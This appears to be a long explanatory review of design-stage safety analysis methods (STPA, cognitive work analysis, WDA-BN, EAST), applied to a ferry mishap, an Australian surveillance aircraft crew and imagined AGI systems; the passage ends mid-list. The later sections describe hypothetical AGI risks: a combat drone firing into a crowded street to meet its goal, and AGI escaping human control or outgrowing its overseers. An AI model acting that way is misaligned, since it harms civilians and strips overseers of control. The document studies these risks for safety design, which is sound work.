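# Design-stage methods for specifying safe behaviour constraints in advanced AI systems

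## What is analysed before a system is built

Design-stage safety analysis means working out, before a system is built, how it could cause harm and what must be true to prevent that harm. Engineers have long done this for aircraft, reactors and railways. Their methods come mostly from human factors, which studies how people and machines work together, and system safety engineering, which studies how accidents arise in a system as a whole. Researchers in both fields have begun to apply these methods to AI agents (language models that plan and act through tools such as email or code execution) and, in theoretical studies, to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to perform most cognitive tasks that people perform.

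Before a system is built, its designer has to decide which behaviours it must never show and judge whether that list is good enough. Most people could write a list in an afternoon. An assistant that handles email, for example, should not forward private messages to strangers or delete things nobody asked it to delete. Judging the list is much harder, because it is difficult to see what is missing from a list written from memory. No method of analysis can prove the list complete. A structured method is still useful because it records which parts of the system the analyst examined and traces each item back to the harm it would prevent, so that a second person can look for gaps.

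### Losses, hazards and constraints

Leveson and Thomas (2018), whose handbook teaches a method called System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), describe a small mishap on the car ferries of coastal Washington state. A local rental company had installed an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved while its engine was off. Cars on a ferry move with their engines off, so the device disabled the rental cars during the crossing. Nobody could drive them ashore, and the ferry system stopped running until enough tow trucks arrived. No part of any car had failed, and the device had worked as its designers intended.

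A loss is an outcome that stakeholders consider unacceptable, such as a death, a polluted river, a leak of private data or, in the ferry case, the service stopping.

A hazard is a system state that leads to a loss if the surrounding conditions are bad enough. On a car ferry, one hazard is that cars on the deck cannot move under their own power. One dead car at the back of a half-empty ferry is a nuisance, but a row of them at the front of a full ferry holds up everybody, so Leveson and Thomas tell analysts to assume the worst surroundings. They also say a hazard should be a state the system never needs to be in. "Aircraft in flight" can end in a crash, but an airline needs its aircraft to fly, so the analyst should instead list two aircraft coming closer together than the minimum separation. A hazard also should not name a component failure, such as a hydraulic leak, because an analyst who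 starts from one cause easily overlooks the others.

A constraint is a condition on behaviour that must hold for the system to stay safe. It limits what may happen without dictating each step. The analyst gets the first constraints by inverting the hazards. For example, cars on the deck must be able to leave under their own power on arrival. Other constraints cover what must happen if the hazard occurs anyway. If a car cannot move, the crew must find out and clear it before it blocks the others. Leveson and Thomas deliberately leave out solutions at this stage, such as a tow truck, an override code or a better motion sensor, because choosing one early can hide a better one.

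A controller is a person, organisation or program that issues commands to a process and receives feedback from it. The anti-theft device is a controller. When its feedback shows that the car is moving with the engine off, it issues a command to disable the car. The problem was that this feedback is the same whether a thief is towing the car or a ferry is carrying it. The deckhand who waves cars aboard and the rental company that decides what to install are also controllers. Together, the people, organisations, rules and technology form a sociotechnical system.

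The analyst decides where that system ends before listing any hazards, and the quality of the list depends partly on that decision. Leveson and Thomas advise including the parts over which the designers have some control. For a nuclear plant, that includes the release of radioactive material but not the wind. If a rental company draws the boundary around the car alone, it will probably never write down the ferry hazard, even if its engineers are careful. If it draws the boundary around its cars wherever customers take them, somebody may ask about boats and car transporters.

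### Boundaries instead of steps

A designer can prescribe what a system does at each step, or can set limits and leave everything inside them open. Human factors researchers argued for setting limits well before anyone applied the argument to AI. *Cognitive Work Analysis* (Naikar, 2011) describes constraints as limits that separate possible or acceptable behaviour from impossible or unacceptable behaviour. Within those limits, people still choose the order of their tasks and how they make decisions. For example, it is always unacceptable to act against a system's purpose, and always impossible to make equipment do something it has no function for. This meaning of "constraint" is broader than the one in the ferry example because it includes physical impossibilities, which nobody has to enforce. Safety analysis needs to focus on the constraints that a person or program could break.

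Kim Vicente, who popularised this approach in his 1999 book *Cognitive Work Analysis*, adopted the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen's distinction between normative, descriptive and formative analysis. A normative analysis sets out how people should do the work, and a descriptive analysis records how they actually do it. A formative analysis identifies the constraints on the work, and so what must hold for the system to behave in a new and desired way.

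Normative, descriptive and formative analyses of loading a ferry would produce different results. A normative analysis would produce a manual that requires lorries to be loaded first, then cars, with engines off and handbrakes on. For a descriptive analysis, someone would spend a week on the car deck and might find that the crew change the order whenever the boat is late. A formative analysis would identify the constraints on any loading method: the deck can bear only so much weight, the boat must stay level, and every vehicle must be able to get off at the other end. These constraints apply whether or not the crew follow the manual, and they would also apply to a loading robot that nobody has designed yet.

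A drawback of formative analysis is that it does not specify what to do next. For this reason, Vicente kept the older techniques and regarded some form of task analysis as indispensable. But a manual covers only the situations its writers thought of, and a field study needs existing work to observe. The designer of a new system often has neither a manual nor existing work to study.

### Where the methods come from

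The preference for boundaries grew out of research on accidents. In the early 1960s, Rasmussen's group at Risø National Laboratory, which did research in support of nuclear power in Denmark, was studying the reliability of reactor instruments. The group found that it could design extremely reliable hardware, but accidents still happened. According to Naikar, the researchers then reviewed 29 nuclear cases and 100 from air transport, and found that human error accounted for about three quarters of the accidents. The errors arose when workers met unfamiliar situations that designers could not have anticipated and no one could have written a procedure for. The group concluded that in nearly all the cases, the workers could have coped if they had known the actual state of the system.

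That last finding is a hindsight judgement about 129 cases, so it is better read as the motive for the approach than as proof of it. The resulting design goal was to give workers information and discretion. Rasmussen, Pejtersen and Schmidt (1990) wrote in *Taxonomy for Cognitive Work Analysis* that design cannot rest on an analysis of existing work procedures, and that users needed a "resource envelope" within which they could improvise as requirements changed. This research led to cognitive work analysis (CWA), a framework with five parts, each concerned with a different kind of constraint.

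In the Risø argument, the people inside the envelope were trained operators who wanted the plant to run safely, so extra freedom was mostly a gain. This assumption may not hold for an AI agent, which may not have that aim or may have it only approximately. In that case, the agent's freedom also produces unwelcome surprises, and safety has to depend more on the constraints.

Nancy Leveson turned to constraints for a different reason, the growing use of software. In traditional hazard analysis, engineers split a system into components, estimate how often each one fails, and combine the estimates. Leveson and Thomas accept that this works well enough for older electromechanical systems. It deals poorly with accidents in which every component meets its requirements but the combination still does harm, as on the ferries. Leveson's accident model, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes),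 therefore treats safety as a control problem, in which accidents happen when nothing adequately enforces the constraints on behaviour. STPA is the hazard analysis method based on this model.

An example in the handbook, from Ioana Koglbauer of the University of Graz, shows why it helps to examine feedback as well as individual components. Pilots kept breaking the rudder pedals in a certified flight simulator, although the same pedals do not break in the real aircraft. The simulator's software leaves out the slight nose-down movement of an aircraft coming to a stop, and without that cue the pilots brake longer and harder than they need to. An engineer who looks only at the pedals will buy stronger ones, or perhaps retrain the pilots, but the better repair is to correct the software.

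Neville Stanton and colleagues developed Event Analysis of Systemic Teamwork (EAST), which maps how tasks, agents and information connect. Analysts can use a later extension to test what happens when those connections break. Erik Hollnagel developed the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) from the observation that everyday work always varies a little, usually without harm. The methods differ most clearly in the question the analyst has to answer.

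| Method | What it builds on | The analyst's central question |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive work analysis (CWA) | Rasmussen's research at Risø, Vicente's book | What limits does the work place on anyone who does it? |
| EAST with Broken Links (EAST-BL) | Stanton's EAST | What goes wrong when information fails to pass between tasks or agents? |
| Work Domain Analysis with Broken Nodes (WDA-BN) | The first part of CWA, a map of a system's purposes, values, functions and resources | What goes wrong when one element of the map fails or performs badly? |
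| STPA | Leveson's STAMP | How could control fail to keep the system within its constraints? |
| FRAM | Hollnagel's work on everyday variation | How can ordinary variation in several activities combine into a harmful outcome? |

### Work that does not exist yet

All of these methods need something to analyse, and at the design stage there may be very little. Sidney Dekker and David Woods named this difficulty the envisioned world problem in 1999. The work that the analyst wants to study does not exist yet. Watching people at their present jobs helps only up to a point, because a new tool changes what they do, what counts as skill, and how things go wrong.

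Woods and Dekker broke the problem down into four difficulties:

- People hold several different pictures of the future at once, and a design that is safe in one of them may not be safe in another.
- A picture of the future can lose touch with what research has already established about the effects of similar changes.
- Every picture is vague about most of what working in that future would involve.
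- Advocates of a new system tend to be overconfident. They expect the effects they have predicted, and only those.

Analysts usually write a detailed description of the future system and its setting, called an envisioned world, and analyse it. Formative analysis suits this better than the alternatives because purposes and physical limits tend to stay the same when technology changes, while procedures often do not. For example, a radio signal between Earth and Mars takes roughly 4 to 20 minutes each way, depending on where the planets are. An analyst can rely on that delay today without knowing what software a Mars crew will use, but can only guess how the crew will divide its work with ground control.

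Anything missing from the system description will also be missing from the analysis. Suppose the analyst imagines an AI agent with access to a calendar, and the product team later gives it a web browser. The analysis will contain no constraints on browsing, however carefully the analyst studied the original description. The only real protection is to repeat the analysis as the design changes. Leveson and Thomas call STPA iterative and allow later steps to add hazards that the analyst missed at the start.

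### How AI developers find hazards now

Ad hoc design means choosing safeguards from experience, discussion or past incidents, without a procedure that requires people to examine every part of the system. Experienced people often choose well without one, and most safeguards in most industries probably began this way. Much of what the leading AI companies do also seems to be ad hoc, judging by their published documents.

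Twelve companies published frontier safety frameworks after the AI Seoul Summit of 2024. Each sets out how a company plans to identify, assess and reduce catastrophic risks from its most capable models. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, reports that the frameworks mention workshops and exercises with experts, internal discussions and expert forecasting as ways of finding hazards, but that none describes a systematic method.

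A company first selects a few risk domains, typically from among cyberattack, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control over the AI itself. Staff and outside experts work out how a model could contribute to serious harm in each domain. The company then sets capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which it considers the harm realistic, and runs model evaluations to test whether a particular model has reached them. If it has, the company is supposed to apply stronger safeguards, or pause if those are not ready.

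Meta's framework shows how detailed this analysis can be. One catastrophic outcome it covers is an attack, automated from start to finish, on a large company's network that has up-to-date software and multi-factor login. Meta sets out a threat scenario for this outcome, lists capabilities that would enable it, and says it maps the causal pathways that could lead to it.

This approach has several strengths. A specialist in pathogens or network intrusion knows routes to harm that a safety engineer with a diagram would never think of, and no general method can replace that knowledge. An evaluation also tests an actual model, which matters because developers cannot reliably predict what a model will be able to do. A threshold fixed in advance lets outsiders check the company against it later, if the wording is firm enough. The chosen domains are also ones where relying on learning from accidents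 would be dangerous, since some of the harms might be irreversible.

The frameworks are weakest on risks outside their chosen domains. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score on risk identification was 16%, and the highest was OpenAI's 32%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have reached 47%. No company scored above 10% on processes for discovering unknown kinds of risk. Amazon and G42 indicate that red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) may turn up new risks, and NVIDIA says that it may test for emerging ones, but no company commits to a process for discovering them.

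The companies give little explanation for their choice of domains. Nine of the twelve monitor between two and four domains, and only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42 scored above 10% on giving reasons for what they leave out. Cohere excludes autonomy and self-replication because, it says, research on how likely such capabilities are is still methodologically immature, a reason that readers can at least dispute. On risk modelling, which means explaining how a named risk would come about, Meta scored 41%, xAI scored 31%, and the others scored between 4% and 29%.

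Stelling and colleagues scored documents, so a company can score badly despite good internal practice if its public policy is thin, or score well on promises it does not keep. They describe their benchmark as aspirational and acknowledge that the scoring involved judgement. Their organisation, SaferAI, also helped to write G42's framework, which came third overall. The Anthropic score refers to version 2.2 of the company's policy, which Anthropic replaced with version 3 in February 2026. These limitations do little to explain the result on unknown risks. Scorers may disagree over whether a passage deserves 25% or 50%, but all twelve companies scored near zero, which suggests that the commitment is missing from their documents, whatever they do in private.

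Better thresholds would still miss many hazards, because a threshold concerns what a model can do and these hazards arise from what surrounds it: which tools it can reach, who approves its actions, and what the approver sees. An agent that falls well short of every cyberattack threshold can still delete the wrong files if it has permission to delete files and nobody finds out in time. Mylius makes the same point about interactions in the system around the model, and proposes STPA as a complement to thresholds and evaluations, or as a check on their coverage. Using STPA alongside evaluations seems reasonable. An evaluation is needed to find out whether a model can write a working exploit, but it will not reveal that the person meant to approve the agent's actions never receives the information needed to refuse one.

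## A surveillance aircraft analysed before it was built

At the end of the 1990s, the Australian government was preparing to buy an airborne early warning and control aircraft that existed only as a concept. This type of surveillance aircraft carries a radar and a team of operators, who work out what is happening in their assigned area and direct friendly fighters and other forces there. The United States already flew two aircraft with a similar role, the Air Force's AWACS and the Navy's E2C, but Australia's would use much newer technology. Australia's defence department had to choose a manufacturer and decide how many people the cabin needed and what each of them would do.

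Australia had little work of this kind to observe. According to *Airbourne Early Warning and Control A Piece of the Puzzle*, written before the aircraft arrived, a few Australian officers had served on American and British aircraft on exchange postings, and American aircraft had joined exercises in Australia. If the department had copied the American crews, it might have adopted habits that came from the limits of older equipment and missed ways of working that newer equipment made possible.

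Neelam Naikar's group at the Defence Science and Technology Organisation, the defence department's research agency, used cognitive work analysis (CWA) instead. Naikar and Penelope Sanderson used it to evaluate the competing design proposals, in a study published in *Human Factors* in 2001. They then used it with Brett Pearce and Dominic Drumm to design the crew, in a study published in the same journal in 2003.

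### Linking equipment to purposes

CWA begins with work domain analysis (WDA), in which the analyst looks for limits set by the work environment. These include the system's purposes, its equipment, and the social rules around it. The analyst records them in an abstraction hierarchy, a layered map that links each piece of equipment to the purposes it serves. For the aircraft, the researchers built the map from defence documents, with help from military experts, scientists, operations analysts and engineers. The table gives a few entries from the map.

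| Level | What the analyst records there | Entries for the aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Functional purposes | Why the system exists | Early warning and control of events in an assigned area |
| Values and priorities | What the crew must preserve while operating it | A "knowledge edge" |
| Purpose-related functions | What has to happen on a mission | Representing the tactical situation |
| Physical functions | What the equipment can do | Sensing information, exchanging information |
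| Physical devices | The equipment itself | Radar, radio voice links |

Moving up a level answers "why?", and moving down answers "how?". The aircraft has a radar to sense information, which the crew needs to represent the tactical situation. This helps them know more than their opponent and so give early warning. In the other direction, representing the tactical situation requires sensing information and passing it on, which takes a radar and radios. The map doesn't refer to any particular mission, so it also applies to missions that nobody has planned.

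An invented example shows how the links expose a gap. One of the missions the researchers studied lasted eight hours, so suppose they add "keeping the crew alert" to the purpose-related functions. Asking "how?" leads down to a physical function, resting away from the consoles, and then to a device, such as a bunk or a spare seat. If a manufacturer has proposed a console for every operator and nowhere to rest, the bottom level has no device for resting. An engineer checking the proposal device by device would probably miss this, because every device in it works. The gap leads to a constraint that part of the crew must be able to rest while the others cover every function.

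A device can also harm something on the list of values. Suppose the values include the aircraft's survival. The radar serves the knowledge edge but also puts survival at risk, because an opponent with a suitable receiver can detect its transmissions. An analyst who records only what each device is for will miss this risk, so the analyst also has to ask which values each device could harm. In this case the answer leads to a constraint that the crew must be able to switch off the radar and still keep a usable picture from other sources. Work Domain Analysis with Broken Nodes extends this search for harm to entries that fail.

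The levels come from research on how people solve problems. Naikar describes a field study from 1973 in which Rasmussen and a colleague asked six professional technicians to talk aloud while they looked for faults in eight kinds of electronic instrument. The researchers recorded 45 cases and analysed 30 in detail. The technicians kept shifting their attention between what the equipment was for and what its parts were doing, and between the whole machine and single components. Rasmussen concluded that a map with these levels would suit people's reasoning whatever the fault was. Six technicians are a small sample for a general theory, although a similar study at a power plant had similar results.

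Naikar and Sanderson used the map as a common basis for evaluating the competing proposals for the purchase. Proposals largely describe equipment, which may differ considerably between manufacturers. With an abstraction hierarchy, evaluators can trace each proposed device up to the functions and values it supports and compare the proposals at those levels. Boeing won the contract and signed it in December 2000, with the first delivery planned for 2006. According to Naikar, the evaluation produced results that existing approaches had not. Nobody tested whether it led to a better choice of aircraft, and the effect of a single analysis on a purchase of this size would be hard to isolate.

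### The other four parts of the framework

Control task analysis covers the work a system needs done, whoever or whatever does it. For the aircraft, the researchers divided a mission into phases, such as flying to the assigned area, working there and returning to base. They also identified ten work problems for the crew to solve. One was managing the crew, which they defined as distributing tasks and resources among its members as conditions change. Another was developing the "recognised air surface picture", the crew's shared picture of the aircraft and ships in the area. The resulting constraints concern what must be done in each phase.

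Strategies analysis covers the different ways of doing the same activity, which require different amounts of time, memory and knowledge. A technician diagnosing a faulty instrument can either recognise a familiar pattern of symptoms or guess a cause, work out what symptoms it would produce, and compare them with the real ones. Technicians in the 1973 study tended to avoid guessing and testing because it takes a lot of effort. The analyst still lists this strategy because a computer might make it easy.

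In social organisation and cooperation analysis, the analyst asks who could do each piece of work and how they could share it. The options depend on people's competence, their access to information and equipment, the coordination required to divide the work, and each person's workload. Safety and regulations can rule out further arrangements. For example, even a skilled operator cannot direct a fighter by voice without access to a radio.

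Worker competencies analysis deals with the limits of human perception and thought. Rasmussen distinguished between practised skill (steering a car), following a familiar rule (stopping at a red light) and reasoning (estimating the travel time to an unfamiliar place). Reasoning is the most demanding, but people need it when something new happens. A crew design that leaves operators no time to think is therefore likely to fail in situations nobody prepared for.

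The researchers formally used only the work domain and control task analyses to design the crew. They explored how people might share the work through a walkthrough with experts, which was simpler than a full analysis of social organisation. Naikar later wrote that the project had applied the ideas about organisation in a limited way. The project is therefore good evidence about the two analyses it formally used, but much weaker evidence about the rest of the framework.

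### Comparing crews that did not exist

The purchasing office wanted to know how large the crew should be, how many levels of command it needed, whether to divide it into subteams, and whether each operator should specialise. A crew of six to ten with two or three levels of command seemed plausible. Four of the designs the researchers compared had two levels of command and no subteams. They differed in crew size (six or ten) and in whether operators had dedicated roles or could fill several.

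Australian military personnel helped the researchers write mission scenarios. Some were routine, such as general surveillance of northern Australia, and others were exceptional, such as supporting allied forces in a battle. In the eight-hour mission, the crew had to deal with 48 major friendly assets and a good deal of hostile activity. The researchers divided each scenario into segments, such as a group of strike aircraft entering a no-fly zone. Experts then worked through the segments one at a time and described what every crew member would do under a given crew design. The researchers recorded this on a whiteboard and noted each time work moved from one person to another.

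In one segment, a single request for help took six exchanges and involved the whole crew of six. The specialist in electronic support, the analysis of intercepted signals, asked the mission commander for help, and the commander assigned a fighter controller. The specialist and the controller then had to agree on how to divide the signals between them. The controller had been working on the air and surface picture, so the commander asked a second controller to take that over, and the first had to brief the second. Finally, the commander told the two remaining crew members, who were working on the same picture, about the change.

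The researchers translated the whiteboard records into the ten work problems and compared the crews. When all the operators could fill several roles, work changed hands less often in a crew of ten than in a crew of six. The two crews of six differed mainly in who maintained the picture. In the crew with dedicated roles, at least one person did nothing else throughout the scenario, whereas in the multi-skilled crew the people responsible for the picture were also directing aircraft at critical moments.

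This mattered because, in the abstraction hierarchy, the picture belongs to the function of representing the tactical situation, which supports the knowledge edge. The researchers concluded that the multi-skilled crew of six might find both harder to maintain. They did not write this result as a safety constraint, but it converts easily into the constraint that directing other aircraft must never leave the picture unattended.

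The researchers used comparisons like these to draw up requirements for the crew and then a design that met them. Naikar describes a flexible arrangement in which crew size, levels of command and roles can all change, rather than one in which everybody has a dedicated role. One version has seven positions, six of which combine at least two roles. A deputy takes over administrative duties when the mission commander needs to concentrate elsewhere. At quieter times, the deputy can do other work or serve as a spare crew member so people can take turns to rest. This flexibility probably addresses the problem with the picture, because the commander can keep one person on it during a busy period without fixing that role for the whole mission.

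Military experts, including some with experience of AWACS and the E2C, judged the design better than those they had produced themselves, and the Royal Australian Air Force adopted it. The researchers' work also led the department to change the aircraft's technical specification to support the crew better. The department made these changes before Boeing signed the contract, so they cost the government nothing.

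### Evidence from a single case

The project shows that people can do this kind of analysis before a system exists, and that a customer may find the results good enough to act on. It does not show that the crew performs well, or that another method would have produced a worse crew. Naikar acknowledges both points. At the time there was no aircraft, mock-up or simulator in which to test a crew. Testing in the finished aircraft would have had a different problem, because a crew might do well thanks to good displays rather than the way it shares its work. A fair comparison would have required several design teams using different methods, and a trial of all their crews in the same aircraft or simulator. The project had neither the time nor the money for this.

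Naikar therefore judges the analysis by whether it influenced the project and whether it contributed something that standard methods could not. The evidence of influence is strong, since the department changed its specification and adopted the crew design. The case for a unique contribution rests more on argument. Standard methods of team design start from existing work or written procedures, and the department had too little of either, so it needed another method. But a few experienced officers with the same scenarios and whiteboard might have reached a similar design without an abstraction hierarchy.

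The experts' approval is also hard to interpret. They compared the new design with their own earlier ones, which may have had far less work behind them, so the difference could be due to extra effort rather than the method. The people who developed the design also reported the verdict. The department sensibly took steps to manage the risk that the crew design would prove unsuitable, which suggests that it did not treat the experts' approval as proof.

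The abstraction hierarchy has better experimental support for another use, designing screen displays. In the experiments Naikar reviews, operators using displays based on the hierarchy generally did better on unusual or complex tasks than operators using existing displays, and no worse on routine ones. Their performance improved further as designers added information from the hierarchy's higher levels. These results make it more plausible that linking equipment to purposes helps people deal with surprises, but they provide little evidence about whether the hierarchy helps a designer choose a crew.

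Crone's *Selecting Measures to Evaluate Complex Sociotechnical Systems* made a narrower comparison, testing whether a constraint-based method or a task-based one was better at suggesting measures that would detect the effect of modifying an aircraft system. Aircrews flew tactical missions in an advanced simulator, with or without the modification. Across two experiments, Crone found no significant difference between the methods. Choosing measures is a different job from designing a crew, but the result is a reason not to assume that analysing constraints always works better than analysing tasks.

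### Leaving room for people and machines to reorganise

Naikar and colleagues apply the same approach to AI in *Designing human-AI systems for complex settings* (2023). They argue that designers should identify the limits that people and machines must stay within, and let them divide the work differently as conditions change. The usual alternative is to decide in advance which tasks belong to people and which to machines.

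Designers often make that decision with a ten-point scale that runs from fully manual to fully automatic. In the middle, the machine proposes an action and a person approves or rejects it. But chess and Go grandmasters have sometimes been unable to tell in time whether a computer's move was brilliant or a mistake, and a person in that position cannot meaningfully approve it. Near the top, the machine acts largely by itself, which is risky when it can fail or invent things. The scale also focuses attention on one person, one machine and one task, while a control room or a military operation has many of each.

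The main evidence for reorganisation comes from studies of human teams. On American aircraft carriers, researchers found that a strict chain of command governed everyday operations. During complex operations, people at lower levels made critical decisions without asking for approval, and roles moved from person to person. Nobody planned or ordered the change. Naikar and colleagues call this self-organisation, and they think groups of people and AI systems will need it too, because no designer can foresee every situation and no central authority can react quickly enough.

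An imagined ambulance service illustrates the idea. A machine assigns the nearest ambulance with a first-aid crew to a broken leg, and the nearest one whose crew can perform resuscitation to a heart attack. A dispatcher notices that the first ambulance is closer to the heart attack and sends both ambulances there. Later, a driver reaches a blocked road and cuts across a golf course, and the machine calculates a new route from the driver's new position. In each case, several people and a machine solve the problem by adjusting to one another, and a fixed division of tasks would have hindered them.

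While both ambulances attend the heart attack, the person with the broken leg is still waiting. The machine might treat the broken leg as dealt with while the dispatcher assumes that the machine has found another ambulance. A designer could guard against this by requiring that every reported emergency stay on the list when its ambulance goes elsewhere, and that the dispatcher and the machine each see the other's changes. Both constraints leave the dispatcher free to send two ambulances.

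CWA suits this approach because it delays deciding who does what. In the work domain, control task and strategies analyses, the analyst does not specify whether a person or a machine will do the work. In the social organisation analysis that follows, the analyst identifies who or what could do each piece of work, excluding only the people and machines that a constraint rules out, so the possibilities for people and machines overlap.

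Naikar and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet demonstrated CWA for designing self-organising groups of people and AI, and that it needs more work before it can properly represent machines with some intelligence. The second gap is serious for safety because an AI system may not share the ship's aims, as sailors on a carrier largely do, and the abstraction hierarchy mixes physical impossibilities with limits that a machine could break. For example, a machine cannot transmit without a connection to the radio, but once connected it could transmit at the wrong time. For AI, the analyst would have to go through the hierarchy again, mark every limit that the machine could break, and find a way to enforce each one.

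The paper also aims for resilience, meaning that the system keeps working when conditions change, which is slightly different from preventing harm. It cites the psychologist Gary Klein's view that insisting on fully safe and reliable technology is too timid and reduces performance. That may be reasonable for an ambulance service, where doing nothing can be fatal. But a designer of an AI agent that can delete files or spend money has good reason to start with tighter limits and relax them as evidence accumulates.

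### The time it takes and what designers get from it

CWA has a reputation for being slow, and its developers largely agree. Rasmussen and colleagues called such an analysis "lengthy and costly" in 1990. Naikar, Hopcroft and Moylan wrote in *Work Domain Analysis* (2005) that it could take even experts a lot of time and effort, and that it was mostly done by people who had helped to develop it or had trained under someone who had. Australian defence projects wanted more of these analyses than the agency could supply. The two main textbooks offered little more than hints on how to do one and seemed to disagree about whether activities belong in the abstraction hierarchy.

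Naikar, Hopcroft and Moylan responded with a nine-step procedure for WDA, from stating the purpose of the analysis to validating the finished map. Naikar later replaced the steps with a set of questions that analysts can take in any order, because experienced analysts go back and forth between them. The questions describe expert practice more faithfully, but they probably make it harder for a beginner to know when the analysis is finished, or for two analysts to arrive at the same map.

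Whether a long analysis is worth the time depends on how expensive late changes would be. It was easy to justify for the Australian government, which was buying an aircraft whose cabin would have been expensive to alter after the contract. But if a company changes its AI agent every few weeks, a slow analysis may be out of date before it is complete.

In *Designing human-AI systems for complex settings*, Naikar and colleagues call the effort of detailed analysis a "sticking point" and suggest a coarser one. Looking back on a detailed study for a military aircraft crew, they found that the final design seemed to depend less on the details than on a general picture of the work. They are not certain, because collecting the details may have been how they came to understand the work. They also suggest treating a whole team as a single actor where that makes sense. They present both ideas, which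 would save time, as suggestions still to be explored.

Another complaint is that CWA gives designers a description when they need a specification. This is fair of the abstraction hierarchy, since "representing the tactical situation" does not tell an engineer how many consoles to install. In the aircraft project, the requirements came from the walkthrough, in which the researchers put particular crews through particular missions and saw where work accumulated. Projects that use CWA therefore need time for a similar step.

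The same is true of safety constraints. A rule that the crew must protect the knowledge edge is too vague to check, but if the rule is that one operator must be assigned to the picture whenever another is directing aircraft in hostile airspace, an engineer can build it into the software and test it in a simulator.

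## Two imagined systems run by AGI: a combat drone and a road network

Paul Salmon, Scott McLean and their colleagues, mostly at the University of the Sunshine Coast in Queensland, wanted to find out what controls an AGI would need. Nobody had built one, so they had far less information than Naikar's group, which knew roughly what a surveillance aircraft would do and had manufacturers' proposals to compare. Salmon's group therefore imagined two systems that an AGI might run, a combat drone and the road network of an Australian state, and worked out what could go wrong in each.

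They chose specific systems because earlier research had rarely described any. *The risks associated with Artificial General Intelligence* (McLean, Read and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 16 journal articles found by searching three databases. Eight were philosophical discussions and five used some kind of modelling. Only three described what the AGI would do. The risks in the articles fell into six groups: escape from human control, unsafe goals, unsafe development, poor ethics, inadequate management and threats to human existence.

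It is hard to design anything from a list like that. An engineer who hears that an AGI might escape human control still doesn't know which people are supposed to control it, or what they need to see to do so. This complaint about vagueness is more convincing than the figure of 16, which probably understates how much research there was because the review left out conference papers, preprints and books, where AI researchers publish a great deal. The search also dates from August 2020.

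Salmon, Carden and Hancock (2021), in *Putting the humanity into inhuman systems*, considered how human factors methods might apply to Prometheus, a fictional AGI invented by the physicist Max Tegmark. They reviewed fifteen categories of method and concluded that all could contribute to designing an AGI, although some would need extending.

### Breaking a drone one node at a time

Salmon, McLean and colleagues (2022), in *It's risk, Jim, but not as we know it*, analysed the combat drone, the first of the two systems to be studied, using Work Domain Analysis with Broken Nodes (WDA-BN). The method starts from an abstraction hierarchy and treats each entry in it as a node. For each node, the analyst supposes that it fails or that the system performs it badly, and asks what harm could follow, using the links between nodes as a guide to where to look for the consequences.

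A much simpler drone than theirs can show the steps. Suppose its purpose is to destroy military targets that a commander has assigned, and its values include protecting civilians. One of its functions is identifying targets, for which it needs a camera. The analyst might start at the bottom of the map and suppose that the camera fails. Without pictures the drone cannot identify anything, so it either returns without firing or fires at the wrong place. This leads to the constraint that the drone must not fire without a current picture of the target, which weapons engineers would probably have thought of without this analysis.

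Next, the analyst imagines that the protection of civilians fails while everything else works. The camera clearly shows the target in a crowded street. Waiting would give the target time to escape, so the drone fires to fulfil its purpose. A test of the equipment would find nothing wrong. The analyst can now write another constraint that the drone must hold its fire when the expected harm to civilians exceeds a limit set by the commander, however valuable the target is. Somebody must still decide how the drone estimates the harm and who checks the estimate.

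Salmon and colleagues found that the most critical risks from their own drone arose when the AGI pursued its goals at the expense of the system's other values, or became so intelligent that people could no longer manage it, rather than when it performed poorly. Read, Salmon and colleagues (2023) reached the same conclusion in *Summoning the demon?* after applying three methods to an imagined drone of this kind. The same eight researchers wrote both papers, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from independent teams.

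### Which of the drone's risks are new

*When tomorrow comes* (Salmon, McLean and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest account of the drone. It combines WDA-BN with EAST-BL, which breaks the flow of information instead of the nodes, and sorts the risks into five categories: sub-optimal performance, goal alignment, super-intelligence, over-control and enfeeblement.

Sub-optimal performance means that the machine does its job badly, for instance by arriving late or misreading a radar return. Salmon and colleagues think that defence organisations' existing design processes can manage most of these risks. This is plausible, because a specification can rule out a late or inaccurate drone and a trial can detect one.

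They say that conventional safety management has never had to deal with goal alignment or super-intelligence risks. The drone that fires into the crowded street is an example of a goal alignment risk, because it pursues its goal in a way that the people who set it would not accept. A super-intelligence risk arises when a machine's abilities outgrow people's ability to manage it. An AGI that redesigns itself would break safety managers' usual assumption that a machine stays much the same after passing its tests, and the 2021 review warns that controls written for the first version might not work on its successors.

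Over-control and enfeeblement are more familiar risks. Enfeeblement means that people rely on a machine for so long that they can no longer do without it. For example, drone pilots may fly by hand so rarely that they can no longer take over in an emergency. Over-control most naturally means that the machine takes decisions which should belong to people. It could also mean that people restrict the machine so tightly that it cannot do its job. A designer would need to consider both meanings, because constraints that prevent the first problem could cause the second. Ordinary automation already causes both over-control and enfeeblement, which may be why the team does not call these risks new. The team still thinks they need controls that existing defence processes do not provide.

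### A machine to run a state's roads

The second system is MILTON (Multi-functional Intelligent Learning Traffic Optimisation Network). McLean, King and colleagues (2023) imagined it in *Forecasting emergent risks in advanced AI systems* as a government-owned AGI that manages all the roads in one Australian state. Its goals are to make the roads safe and efficient, limit their damage to the environment, and keep them affordable. It controls self-driving vehicles, electronic signs, surveillance systems and other intelligent equipment along the roads. A team of technicians, programmers and computer scientists oversees it.

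In 2023, McLean and colleagues assumed that MILTON would start work around 2050, based on forecasts that AGI would arrive between 2040 and 2070. They expected fully self-driving cars to share the roads of 2050 with partly automated cars and ordinary ones. If a government installed a MILTON much sooner, the system would have to deal with more human drivers and could steer fewer vehicles directly, so links that carry warnings to people would matter more.

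The researchers built this envisioned world in three online workshops. In the first, they discussed which jobs now done on the roads an AGI could take over. In the other two, they drew an abstraction hierarchy for MILTON, starting from its goals and then asking what people, machines and infrastructure it would need. They also considered privacy, fairness and whether the public would accept it. They could build on earlier work, because some of them had already used Leveson's STAMP to model how Australia controls its roads today.

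Six of the researchers then met for two days to turn the description into the three networks that EAST requires. The other two reviewed the result, and the group revised it until everyone agreed.

- The task network contains five broad tasks, which cover 37 sub-tasks. The five are operating the roads, monitoring the roads, operating the AGI, managing the AGI, and managing public relations.
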